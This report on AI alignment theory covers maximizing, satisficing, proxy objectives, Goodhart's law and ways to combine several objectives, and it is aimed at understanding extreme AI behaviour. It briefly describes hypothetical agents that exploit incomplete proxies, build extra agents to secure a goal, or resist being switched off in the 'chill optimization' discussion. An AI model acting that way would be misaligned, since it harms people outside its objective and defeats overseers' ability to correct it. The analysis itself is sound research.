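# Vague and Plural Objectives, Robust Satisficing, and the Extremes of Maximization

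## Maximizing, satisficing and what counts as extreme behavior

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person, a firm or a machine, should choose among its options. Its standard advice is to maximize, which means scoring every outcome on one scale and taking the option that scores highest. Some artificial intelligence researchers worry about capable agents that maximize on a scale that leaves something out. They expect such an agent to push the world toward an extreme and sacrifice whatever the scale ignores.

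One family of remedies for extreme behavior loosens the agent's objective. The agent may be given several aims instead of one, aims that are vaguely defined, an instruction to stop at results that are good enough, or a preference for choices that will still turn out well if it has misjudged its situation. The SatisfIA project, which designs agents that do not maximize, gives them goals in the form of constraints it calls aspirations, and its members expect this to make extreme actions less likely. Peter Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that a single utility function causes problems when an agent must pursue several objectives that do not reduce to one another. Whether such remedies work depends on which one is used and on what "extreme" means.

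### Utility and maximizers

Utility is a number that measures how good, or how strongly preferred, an outcome is. When an agent is unsure what a choice will lead to, the usual rule is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results to get the choice's expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The last column below gives the worst that can happen.

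| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4, so the walker should take it. An agent that chooses this way is a *maximizer*, meaning that it picks an option that scores highest, or highest in expectation, on a single measure. The measure need not be selfish, so someone who prefers giving money away to spending it on dinners can also be a maximizer. A *proxy objective* is a measure that an agent pursues in place of what people value.

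The size of the utilities matters as well as their order. Suppose the umbrella is worth 4 in any weather, getting wet is worth 2, and a dry walk with free hands is worth 8. The ranking of the outcomes has not changed, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So anyone who writes an objective for an agent has to get the proportions right, and where several goods are at stake there may be no right proportions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry expresses doubt that pleasure, knowledge, friendship and health trade off against each other in one correct way. Assigning utilities means deciding, for example, whether the life of an ascetic monk contains more good than the life of a happy libertine, even if that question has no answer.

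### When nobody knows the probabilities

The umbrella calculation requires a probability of rain. In 1957 the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa distinguished choices under risk, where the agent knows how likely each outcome is, from choices under uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or even meaningless. In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad trace how researchers in engineering and policy analysis have since subdivided choices under uncertainty. Those researchers speak of *deep uncertainty*, which here means that the evidence does not justify any single probability distribution.

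If the walker is in a country whose climate is unknown, the chance of rain might be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility somewhere between 8 and 2, while taking it has an expected utility of 5, so maximizing expected utility doesn't settle the choice until someone picks a probability. The walker can always pick a best guess. But according to Mogensen and Thorstad, much of the work on deep uncertainty is driven by the worry that the best option on that guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other guesses that fit the evidence equally well.

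Under an older rule, *maximin*, the agent ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. The walker's worst case is 5 with the umbrella and 0 without it, so the walker takes it. With the second set of utilities the worst cases are 4 and 2, so maximin still favors the umbrella, even if the chance of rain is known to be 0.6 and expected utility favors leaving it. Maximin drops only the probabilities, so the agent still ranks every option and takes the one at the top.

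### Simon's proposal

To maximize expected utility, an agent must attach a definite payoff to every outcome, rank all the payoffs and know the probabilities. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in any complex choice. He suggested a simpler payoff with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon called the dividing line an "aspiration level," a term from psychology. This report uses the more general word *threshold*. *Satisficing*, which Simon named a year later, means choosing an option that meets the threshold without requiring the best.

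Simon argued that a seller can rationally accept $16,000 for a house even though $25,000 would be better. Offers tend to arrive one after another, and the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so it makes sense to take the first satisfactory one. The threshold for a satisfactory offer rises when good options turn up easily and falls when they do not.

Simon extended the idea to people who pursue several values with no common denominator, such as someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. Each value gets its own threshold, and an option is satisfactory if it meets all of them, so the person needs no exchange rate between salary and climate. When an action could lead to more than one outcome, Simon's rule required every possible outcome to be satisfactory. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), an earlier draft for the RAND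 Corporation, also listed looser tests, such as an expected payoff above the threshold. Later writers have given "satisficing" still more meanings.

Simon's reason for all this was to save thought, not to moderate behavior. In one experiment with chess positions, he estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves allowed about 10²⁴ legal variations, and that a player looking only for a clearly good line could examine fewer than 100. He also observed that a player who finds a forced checkmate plays it without checking whether another move would also force one. Checkmate is the most drastic outcome in chess, so if satisficing makes an agent gentler, something other than its definition must be the cause.

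### A stock of 100 units

A small example, invented for the purpose and not drawn from the literature, will make it possible to compare the different rules. An agent controls a shared stock of 100 units. It takes x units for one use and y units for another, and it leaves z units for everyone else, so that x + y + z = 100. People judge the result by

value = √x + √y + √z.

The square roots represent diminishing returns. The first unit in a share adds 1 to the value, and the hundredth adds about 0.05. Moving a unit from a large share to a much smaller one therefore always raises the value. The value is highest, at 17.3, when the three shares are equal at 33⅓ units each.

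When told to maximize only x, the agent chooses (100, 0, 0), which people value at 10. That is the lowest score any division of the stock can get, tied with the two others that put everything into a single share. The agent leaves nothing in y or z because each unit there would be one fewer in x.

Here, z is the measure of moderation. The x-maximizer leaves z at 0, whereas people would have chosen 33⅓.

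### Four senses of "extreme"

Choosing (100, 0, 0) seems extreme in every way at once, so it is easy to overlook that people can object to it for several different reasons.

One complaint is that the allocation sits at a corner of the set of possible allocations, with one share as large as it can be and the others empty. *Extremal behavior* here means driving some quantities to the edge of what is possible. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the best-known argument that maximizers tend toward such extremes. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training an AI to make people smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, replied that the highest score would go to a universe tiled with microscopic smiling faces, since more faces fit if they are smaller. But the same article grants that if human values were simple enough to write out in full, the most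 extreme option by that measure would be the one people want. In the stock example, (100, 0, 0) would be ideal if people cared only about x.

A second complaint is that the agent neglects goods its objective does not mention, sacrificing them to pursue the objective. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those others. The "often" and the "if" both matter, and later theorems on incomplete objectives have established some of the conditions under which this happens.

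Neglect can also lead to results that are merely silly. *Optimized Diet*, an example from a textbook on linear programming, concerns a canteen that must add enough vitamin A, vitamin C and fiber to each dish at the lowest cost. The cheapest solution is 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 grams of cabbage and 290 grams of pickled cucumber left over in the cellar, for about seven cents. It meets every requirement, but nobody would want to eat it. The textbook also tells a story, without fully vouching for it, about George Dantzig, who devised the standard method for solving such problems. In the story, he tried to optimize his own diet by computer, and the result was several liters of vinegar a day. When he excluded vinegar, the result was about 200 bouillon cubes. Neglect can also occur away from the edge, where no share is empty. For example, an agent that ignores z might stop at (50, 45, 5), which leaves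 others only a twentieth of the stock. People value that outcome at 16.0, well short of a disaster.

Appetite is a separate matter, and differences in it appear when the stock is larger. Given 1,000 units, the x-maximizer takes them all, while an agent that wants 100 units of x and has no use for more leaves 900. The two behave identically on the original stock. *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reserves "restrained" for agents that have no scope-sensitive goals, whether as means or as ends. A goal is scope-sensitive, roughly, if more of something always serves it better.

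An agent with the right values can still seek resources without limit. An agent that maximizes √x + √y + √z, exactly what people care about, always leaves a third of the stock for others. But increasing the stock from 100 to 1,000 would raise the value from 17.3 to 54.8, so the agent has a reason to look for ever larger stocks. A limited goal doesn't guarantee limited effort either. In another case from *Edge instantiation*, an agent scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. If it maximizes its expected score, it has a reason to do more than pour four buckets, because it can raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building more agents to keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

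Finally, a result can be catastrophic by people's own values. The square-root formula does not show this, because it values an empty share at zero, whereas a logarithm would treat it as infinitely bad. So suppose that everyone else needs at least 10 units to survive. Then (50, 45, 5) is a catastrophe, even though it is not on an edge. An agent with moderate aims that neglects no one can also cause a catastrophe by overestimating the stock. If it wants an equal split and believes the stock holds 100 units, it takes two shares of 33⅓ and leaves the rest. But if the stock holds only 70, the others are left with 3⅓.

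### Four questions

Behavior can be extreme in one sense but not in another, so an agent that becomes more moderate in one sense might be no safer in the others. The proposed remedies are also distinct, and we should ask a separate question about each.

An objective is plural if it is made of several goods or requirements. Plurality alone determines very little about how an agent chooses. A shopper who scores phones on price and battery life, at fixed weights, has a plural objective and is still a maximizer. A plural objective helps the stock only if an agent that cares about both x and y leaves more for z than one that cares about x alone.

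Does it help if the objective is vague, leaving unsettled how its parts weigh against each other or where its boundaries lie? Such vagueness concerns value, and is easy to confuse with ignorance about facts. Someone may know exactly what two jobs will be like and still be unable to say how much salary makes up for a bad climate. The entry on rivals to expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities and goods that resist comparison as separate challenges to expected utility theory.

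Giving an agent a threshold to reach does not always make it stop there. Simon's house seller wants only money, which is not a vague goal, and he stops at $15,000. The cauldron agent also has a threshold but does not stop. To judge whether thresholds help, we need to explain this difference and say what happens to the units an agent does not need.

*Robustness* is how wrong an agent's best estimate can be while a decision still meets its threshold, and *robust satisficing* means preferring the decision that meets the threshold across the widest range of possibilities. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim formalized this idea in info-gap theory. Robustness and satisficing usually go together, but Mogensen and Thorstad point out that neither logically requires the other. They cite Martin Starr's 1966 rule, which seeks robustness without a threshold: the agent considers every possible assignment of probabilities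 and picks the option that comes out best on the largest share of them. Whether seeking robustness helps also depends on whom it protects, because an agent can make very sure of its own x and y by leaving less for everyone else.

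## What happens when an incomplete objective is optimized

The x-maximizer empties z because every unit left in z is one fewer in x. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows how far this reasoning generalizes.

In this model, people care about L attributes of the world, and a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one per attribute. People's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so every state s must satisfy a constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so people cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. People cannot write down all of U, so they give an agent a proxy objective that depends on only J < L of the attributes. The agent then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as close as it can get to its highest feasible value. In the stock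 example, L is 3, the floors are 0, and the x-maximizer has a proxy with J = 1.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final. This argument holds however the proxy weighs the attributes it counts, so an agent whose proxy rises with both x and y will still leave z at 0.

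Neglecting z need not be a disaster. People value the best division with nothing in z, (50, 50, 0), at 14.1, compared with 17.3 for an equal split. The size of the loss depends on how bad it is for z to be at its minimum.

### How much neglect costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being.

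For example, suppose all four floors are 0, revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. The agent raises revenue and engagement together and lowers diversity and well-being together.

| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

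The proxy and the utility rise together up to the midpoint. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the utility falls to below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted a similar rise and fall in utility, and found an eventual loss whichever two of the four attributes they put in the proxy.

With lower floors the loss can grow without limit. Their second theorem shows that this happens under a condition called compactness. For any level of utility u, however low, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be closed and bounded. This means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. When it holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of some missing attribute is low enough. The proof uses the same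 exchange as before. Among the states worth at least u, one scores highest on the proxy, and the agent can beat that score by lowering the missing attribute a little further. The converse also holds, so without compactness unlimited loss is not guaranteed.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Sven Neth considers compactness too weak because real floors may not be low enough for the theorem to apply. In his example, there are two goods, happiness x and beauty y, with utility x + y and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends at about (4.25, 0), which is a loss if the world started at (3, 3) but a slight gain if it started at (2, 2). Neth also considers compactness too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can surely do harm even when utility has such a limit.

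Neth proposes a condition under which, by the first theorem, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The condition is that some good missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than today's. In the stock example, no division with z at 0 is worth more than 14.1. An agent that maximizes some mix of x and y will therefore do harm if it starts from an equal split, worth 17.3, but might do some good if it starts from (98, 1, 1), worth 11.9. None of these results shows how quickly an incomplete proxy fails, so it may serve people well for a long time first.

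### Goodhart's law

The pattern in the table is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy. Keith Hoskin later reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern popularized it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025).

In the recommender, the measure fails because the counted attributes use up resources that the uncounted ones need. A measure can also fail because it contains errors. Suppose the measure equals the goal plus an error. An agent that searches for very high scores will find options where the goal is high, the error is high, or both. Which of these it mostly finds depends on whether the goal or the error takes extreme values more readily.

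Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two cases that show Goodhart's law is a tendency rather than a strict law. In the first, the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error. Raising the measure then keeps raising the goal, even though the correlation between the two shrinks toward zero among the top-scoring options. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign." If the goal has twice the variance of the error and the two are independent, about two thirds of a very high score comes from the goal. In the second case, the error has a heavy tail, so huge errors are far more common than on a bell curve, and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Very high scores then consist almost entirely of error, and the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum.

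### Changing the objective along the way

Both of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume that people choose a proxy once and then leave the agent alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can do better than this, at least if utility and the constraint are suitably curved.

One remedy is to forbid the agent from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. This is hard to enforce when the omitted attributes are numerous and perhaps unknown.

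Another remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. This fails if the agent may be wasteful, because it could then destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an attribute the proxy omits only as far as it must to raise one the proxy includes. At each update, people name the J attributes that currently matter most to them per unit of resources. Each round then leaves people better off, provided that the agent moves slowly compared with the time between updates. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most important attributes matter equally.

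If people combine the two remedies, the process converges on the outcome they like best. In each round, they name only the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit, and the agent holds everything else fixed. From a division of (60, 30, 10), people would name x and z, and the agent would even them out to (35, 30, 35), raising the value from 16.4 to 17.31. The next round evens out y and one of the others, and repeated rounds approach the equal split.

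Neth doubts that anyone could follow this procedure. People would have to know how much each attribute matters in every state, which means measuring the utility that the proxy was supposed to replace. His own suggestion, "chill optimization," requires them to know only whether life is improving. They let the agent pursue the best proxy they have, stop it when things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. But it can be hard to tell whether life is improving, since harm may come late or have another cause. An AI system might also resist being switched off.

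### An objective that names every good

Neth points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems cover only "subset proxies," which ignore some of the attributes entirely, so they don't establish what happens when a proxy leaves nothing out. Such a proxy might still combine the attributes too simply, for example by adding up x and y when the two deserve different weights. A proxy might also track something people don't care about at all but believe to be correlated with what they do care about.

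*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) covers proxies that count everything as part of a more general model. In the model, researchers train an agent until its value function g passes some test of similarity to the human value function f, then deploy it to optimize the world with power k. At k = 0, every state keeps its original probability. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability gathers where g is close to its maximum. One way to optimize is to multiply each state's probability by eᵏᵍ and rescale the results to add up to 1.

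Cross and colleagues call a proxy η-catastrophic if unlimited optimizing power brings expected human value down to η or below, whatever the original probabilities and however the agent optimizes. If human value falls to its lowest possible level, they call the proxy catastrophic. This demanding definition excludes proxies that ruin the world under only some ways of optimizing.

The paper's simplest test applies to a world with finitely many states, each worth between 0 and 1. A proxy g passes if it differs from f, the value people assign, on no more than a certain fraction of the states. If people consider no state perfect, so that f is always below 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever the test allows one wrong state. The paper's example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction, where the trains crash if both of them turn.

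| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent values three of the four states correctly, but with enough power it will choose the crash. A weak optimizer with the same values does little harm. If the four states start out equally likely and the agent uses the exponential rule, expected human value is 0.50 at k = 0, 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and less than 0.01 at k = 50. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and a test would have to rule out an error on each one.

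The test can allow more errors and still be safe when people consider some states perfect. If f also takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must underrate every perfect state and overrate a terrible one, so it can pass only if the test allows at least one more error than there are perfect states.

In a continuous world, researchers can test a proxy g by sampling states and requiring that g rarely differ from f by more than some tolerance. However small the tolerance and however rare the permitted exceptions, some catastrophic proxy passes. One such proxy equals f except for a very thin spike at the state people consider worst, where g reaches its maximum. Sampling will almost never land on the spike, but a powerful optimizer will find it.

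A limit on the proxy's error at every state would limit the harm from maximizing it. If g is never wrong by more than ε, maximizing g leaves people at most 2ε worse off than the best state would, because g can overrate the chosen state by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) contains a more general bound, in which the possible loss grows with the proxy's largest overestimate anywhere. In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* (2026), an informal account of the fragility paper, Cross accepts that a limit at every state would exclude the worst proxies but doubts that anyone could guarantee it, since a change in a tiny region is enough to break it.

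For plural objectives, the most important case is one where training succeeds in making the agent care about everything people care about. Then g rises whenever any attribute rises, and it can differ from f only in how it trades the attributes off against one another. Cross and colleagues call this a tradeoff proxy. An agent that maximizes one always ends up on the *frontier*, the set of options where it cannot increase one attribute without reducing another, but it may end up anywhere on it. When the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people, because even the worst point on the frontier maximizes some objective that counts every attribute.

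Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals, so the two trade off along a frontier. At one end, the agent serves as many meals as it can and satisfies nobody, and at least one proxy for the tradeoff ranks that end highest.

In the stock example every division is on the frontier, because one more unit in any share means one fewer in another. An agent that maximizes 2x + y + z counts all three shares, but a unit is worth 2 in x and only 1 in y or z, so it chooses (100, 0, 0), as the x-maximizer did. People value that division at 10, the lowest value of any division, so the proxy is catastrophic in the full sense. Adding z to the objective has done nothing for everyone else. A proxy with diminishing returns would behave differently, so how an objective combines the goods matters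 as well as which goods it includes.

These theorems answer only part of Neth's criticism. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under their conditions, *every* proxy that omits something eventually does harm. Cross and colleagues show the much weaker claim that *some* proxy does harm even though it omits nothing. Neth had in mind proxies that are simpler than the true values, whereas the general proof uses an elaborate function tailored to reach a given bad point. Neth observes that the first theorem already covers correlated proxies, because its proof doesn't require people to value what the proxy counts. Maximizing such a proxy still drives everything outside it to its minimum, including whatever people wanted.

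### How likely a bad proxy is

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, and they describe the spiked function as not particularly natural. To say how likely such a proxy is, they would need a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce. An obvious candidate gives more probability to simpler functions, meaning those that shorter computer programs can produce. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a follow-up post, shows that the probability of catastrophe can be arbitrarily close to 1 if the language has a very short program for one catastrophic function, or close to 0 if it favors a harmless function. One commenter also questioned whether a value function learned from a huge amount of data would be simple at all. Estimating the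 probability of a catastrophic proxy will require studying how real training works.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, get further by considering the average outcome. For an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy, they calculate the minimum information about people's preferences that the proxy must contain to keep the average outcome above a safety threshold. This minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other grows as it becomes harder to predict which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, because the proxy must then identify many safe fallbacks.

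The minimum can be small. If the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline for optimizing an arbitrary objective is 0.01, the first factor is only 2.3 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, the size of a small computer file. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare, as Marklund and colleagues believe they are. They suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and the list of fallbacks might have millions or billions of entries.

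Their main theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so nothing people reveal about one outcome helps the agent judge a similar one. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, and they argue that the requirement stays large if the outcomes within a group are about equally attainable. Even the relaxed assumption is severely restrictive. Learning from examples works only because similar cases tend to have similar values, so this is probably the weakest point in the argument.

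All these disasters also require a great deal of optimization. Marklund and colleagues prove that a limited amount can be useful even when the proxy contains very little information. They penalize the agent for straying from a harmless default behavior. If the available defaults differ at all in how well they turn out, optimizing some proxy with a strong enough penalty does better on average than the default alone. They call this "Goldilocks' Law." Cross and colleagues also favor limiting optimization and suggest quantilizers, which choose from a top-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

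## Pursuing several objectives at once

The agent that maximizes 2x + y + z shows that naming more goods is not enough to make an agent moderate. To compare ways of combining goods, suppose the designers forgot z and gave the agent an objective that mentions only x and y.

| Rule | What the agent maximizes | Division | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.6x + 0.4y | (100, 0, 0) | 10 |
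| Concave sum | √x + √y | (50, 50, 0) | 14.1 |
| Strict priority | x, with y to break ties | (100, 0, 0) | 10 |
| Maximin | the smaller of x and y | (50, 50, 0) | 14.1 |
| Soft maximin | ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y) | (50, 50, 0) | 14.1 |
| Set-points | −(x − 20)² − (y − 20)² | (20, 20, 60) | 16.7 |

Only the last rule leaves anything for everyone else.

### Weighted sums

Turning several scores into one is called *scalarization*, and the simplest way to do it is to multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. If the sum is 0.6x + 0.4y, moving a unit from y to x adds 0.6 and subtracts 0.4, while moving a unit from z to x just adds 0.6. These changes are the same for every unit, so the agent keeps moving units to x until y and z are empty. The weights determine only which corner the agent chooses. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49 it chooses (100, 0, 0), and with the weights swapped it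 chooses (0, 100, 0).

A weighted sum leads to a corner here because the limit on resources is also a straight line. The content recommender in the last section added up revenue and engagement, yet it ended with 7.07 of each. Its limit applied to the sum of the squares, so each further unit of revenue required giving up more engagement than the one before. Maximizing a weighted sum can produce a mixture when the frontier bulges outward, as it does there.

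Linear weighting never selects a point in the middle of a frontier that bends inward. Suppose the only options for x and y are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). All three are on the frontier, but if the weights add up to 1, (4, 4) always scores 4, and one of the other two always scores at least 5. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) raises this among other objections to linear weighting.

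### Diminishing returns

A concave function, such as a square root, has diminishing returns. An agent that maximizes √x + √y chooses equal shares, (50, 50, 0). Its choice is also less sensitive to the exact weights. With 0.6√x + 0.4√y it chooses about (69, 31, 0), and with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 it chooses about (52, 48, 0).

Some people think this is enough to make an agent moderate. In the post *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research argues that powerful AI agents should not optimize any objective at all. One commenter replied that designers could keep ordinary reward functions if the rewards included conflicting goals and had diminishing returns. Conflicting goals alone would not be enough, because the agent could work out which goal is worth more and ignore the others, as it does with a weighted sum. Diminishing returns alone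 would not be enough either, since an agent that maximizes √x still takes all 100 units. With both, the agent turns to its other goals as it satisfies one, and it settles at a balance that looks like satisficing.

The commenter's conditions were that both properties must hold for everything in the agent's objective and continue to hold outside training, and that the balance must be acceptable to people. There must also be no hidden way to serve all the goals at once, because the goals would then no longer restrain each other.

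Heitzig answered that an agent will exploit whatever its utility function omits, whether or not the goals it includes conflict. Designers may fail to foresee a side effect. The division (50, 50, 0) supports his point, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem would predict. Although x and y compete, taking a unit from z can increase either one without reducing the other. An omitted good is therefore the kind of hidden opportunity that the commenter wanted to rule out.

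Heitzig instead proposes having the agent aim for a moderate score. If the recommender aimed for a proxy score of 6, it could stop when revenue and engagement were each at 3. Diversity and well-being would then fall only from 7 to 6.4 each, and utility would be 18.8, compared with 14.1 after full optimization.

A concave sum protects z if it includes z, but the amount protected depends heavily on the weight on √z. With equal weights, the agent leaves a third of the stock. If the designers set that weight to 0.1, the agent leaves only half a unit, because each variable's share is proportional to the square of its weight.

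Another approach is to choose an objective that omits less. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI should promote people's power, meaning their ability to pursue many different goals. Their measure adds up power across people while penalizing inequality and risk, and the AI maximizes it only softly. They cautiously suggest that this might be safer than giving the AI a utility function directly.

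### Strict priority and soft maximin

Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, the agent compares options on its most important goal and looks at the next goal only to break a tie. If x comes first, the agent chooses (100, 0, 0) because no other option ties with it on x. Designers can avoid this by capping the first goal. If x counts only up to 20 units and y comes second, the agent chooses (20, 80, 0). If z comes first with a cap of 30 and x comes second with no cap, it chooses (70, 0, 30). The agent protects goals in the top tier up to their caps, but it may sacrifice everything below them. Roland Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, therefore warns that the top tier must include every objective on which an extreme loss would be unacceptable.

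An agent can apply maximin to goals as well as to possible outcomes, judging each option by the goal it serves worst. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas point out in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* that this becomes inflexible when there are dozens of goals, and they call the result decision paralysis. Almost any action sets back at least one goal slightly, so the agent usually does nothing.

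Their remedy is a compromise between maximin and a plain sum. The agent scores an action's effect v on each goal, with doing nothing as zero. It then transforms each score and adds up the results. The transformation that did best in their tests is

f(v) = ln(1 + cv) if v is positive, and f(v) = 1 − e⁻ᶜᵛ otherwise,

where c sets the scale. Gains count for less and less as they grow, while the penalty for losses grows exponentially. Here is what three agents would make of two possible actions, with c = 1.

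| Effect on the two goals | Plain sum | Maximin | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 and −0.5 | 4.5, act | −0.5, do nothing | 1.1, act |
| +5 and −3 | 2, act | −3, do nothing | −17.3, do nothing |

Under the soft rule, an agent accepts a small loss for a large gain but refuses a serious loss. Which losses count as serious depends on the units. If the second goal is measured in units a tenth of the size, a loss of 0.5 becomes a loss of 5, and the soft score of the first action drops from 1.1 to about −146. Smith and colleagues list scaling as a problem for future work. They also suggest that an agent ask a human for help when the soft rule excludes the action that a plain sum would choose and the agent has no other usable plan.

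None of this protects z in the stock example, because emptying z harms other people but doesn't set back any of the agent's goals.

### Set-points

Living things need enough food, water and warmth, and too much of any of them is harmful. *Homeostasis* is the process of keeping such quantities near a target, or *set-point*. Pihlakas proposes building AI systems with goals of this kind. He suggests a score like

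−Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the weight of goal i. Squaring makes one large deviation worse than several small ones, so twice the normal amount of food cannot make up for a lack of water.

With targets of 20 for x and 20 for y and equal weights, the agent chooses (20, 20, 60). It is still a maximizer, but it can now reach the highest possible score, zero, with the resources it has, and exceeding either target would lower the score. Other people get 60 units although the objective does not include them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not apply, because freeing up resources no longer lets the agent raise its score. If the stock grew to 1,000 units, the agent would leave 960 for them.

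This result depends on the penalty for overshooting. If units beyond 20 neither raised nor lowered the score, the objective would give the agent no reason to choose between (20, 20, 60) and (50, 50, 0). Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about agents with a single goal. Making the utility function flatter does not stop such an agent from pursuing more, so they suggest a function that falls once the agent has received a satisfactory amount.

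Designers must also decide whether to score each outcome or the average outcome. Suppose an agent keeps y at 20 and flips a coin to choose between 0 and 40 units of x. It takes 20 units of x on average, so the formula gives the average outcome a perfect score, but it gives each actual outcome −400. An agent judged on averages can therefore swing between extremes and still count as balanced. Vamplew and colleagues recommend scoring each outcome when people care about how every episode turns out.

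### Whether several objectives are really one

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. *Reward is Enough*, by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, argues that maximizing a reward could account for all of intelligence. This reward is a single number, which the paper says could represent weighted combinations of goals.

In response, Vamplew and colleagues argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. Animals seem to work this way, since they need to respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days. Even if the brain does combine its drives into a single value, the weight of each drive changes when the animal is hungry or thirsty. Vamplew and colleagues also consider a single reward dangerous. Silver and his coauthors had imagined an agent, rewarded for collecting round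 pebbles, that invents new technologies and builds a corporation to get more of them. Vamplew and colleagues think this agent closely resembles the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips.

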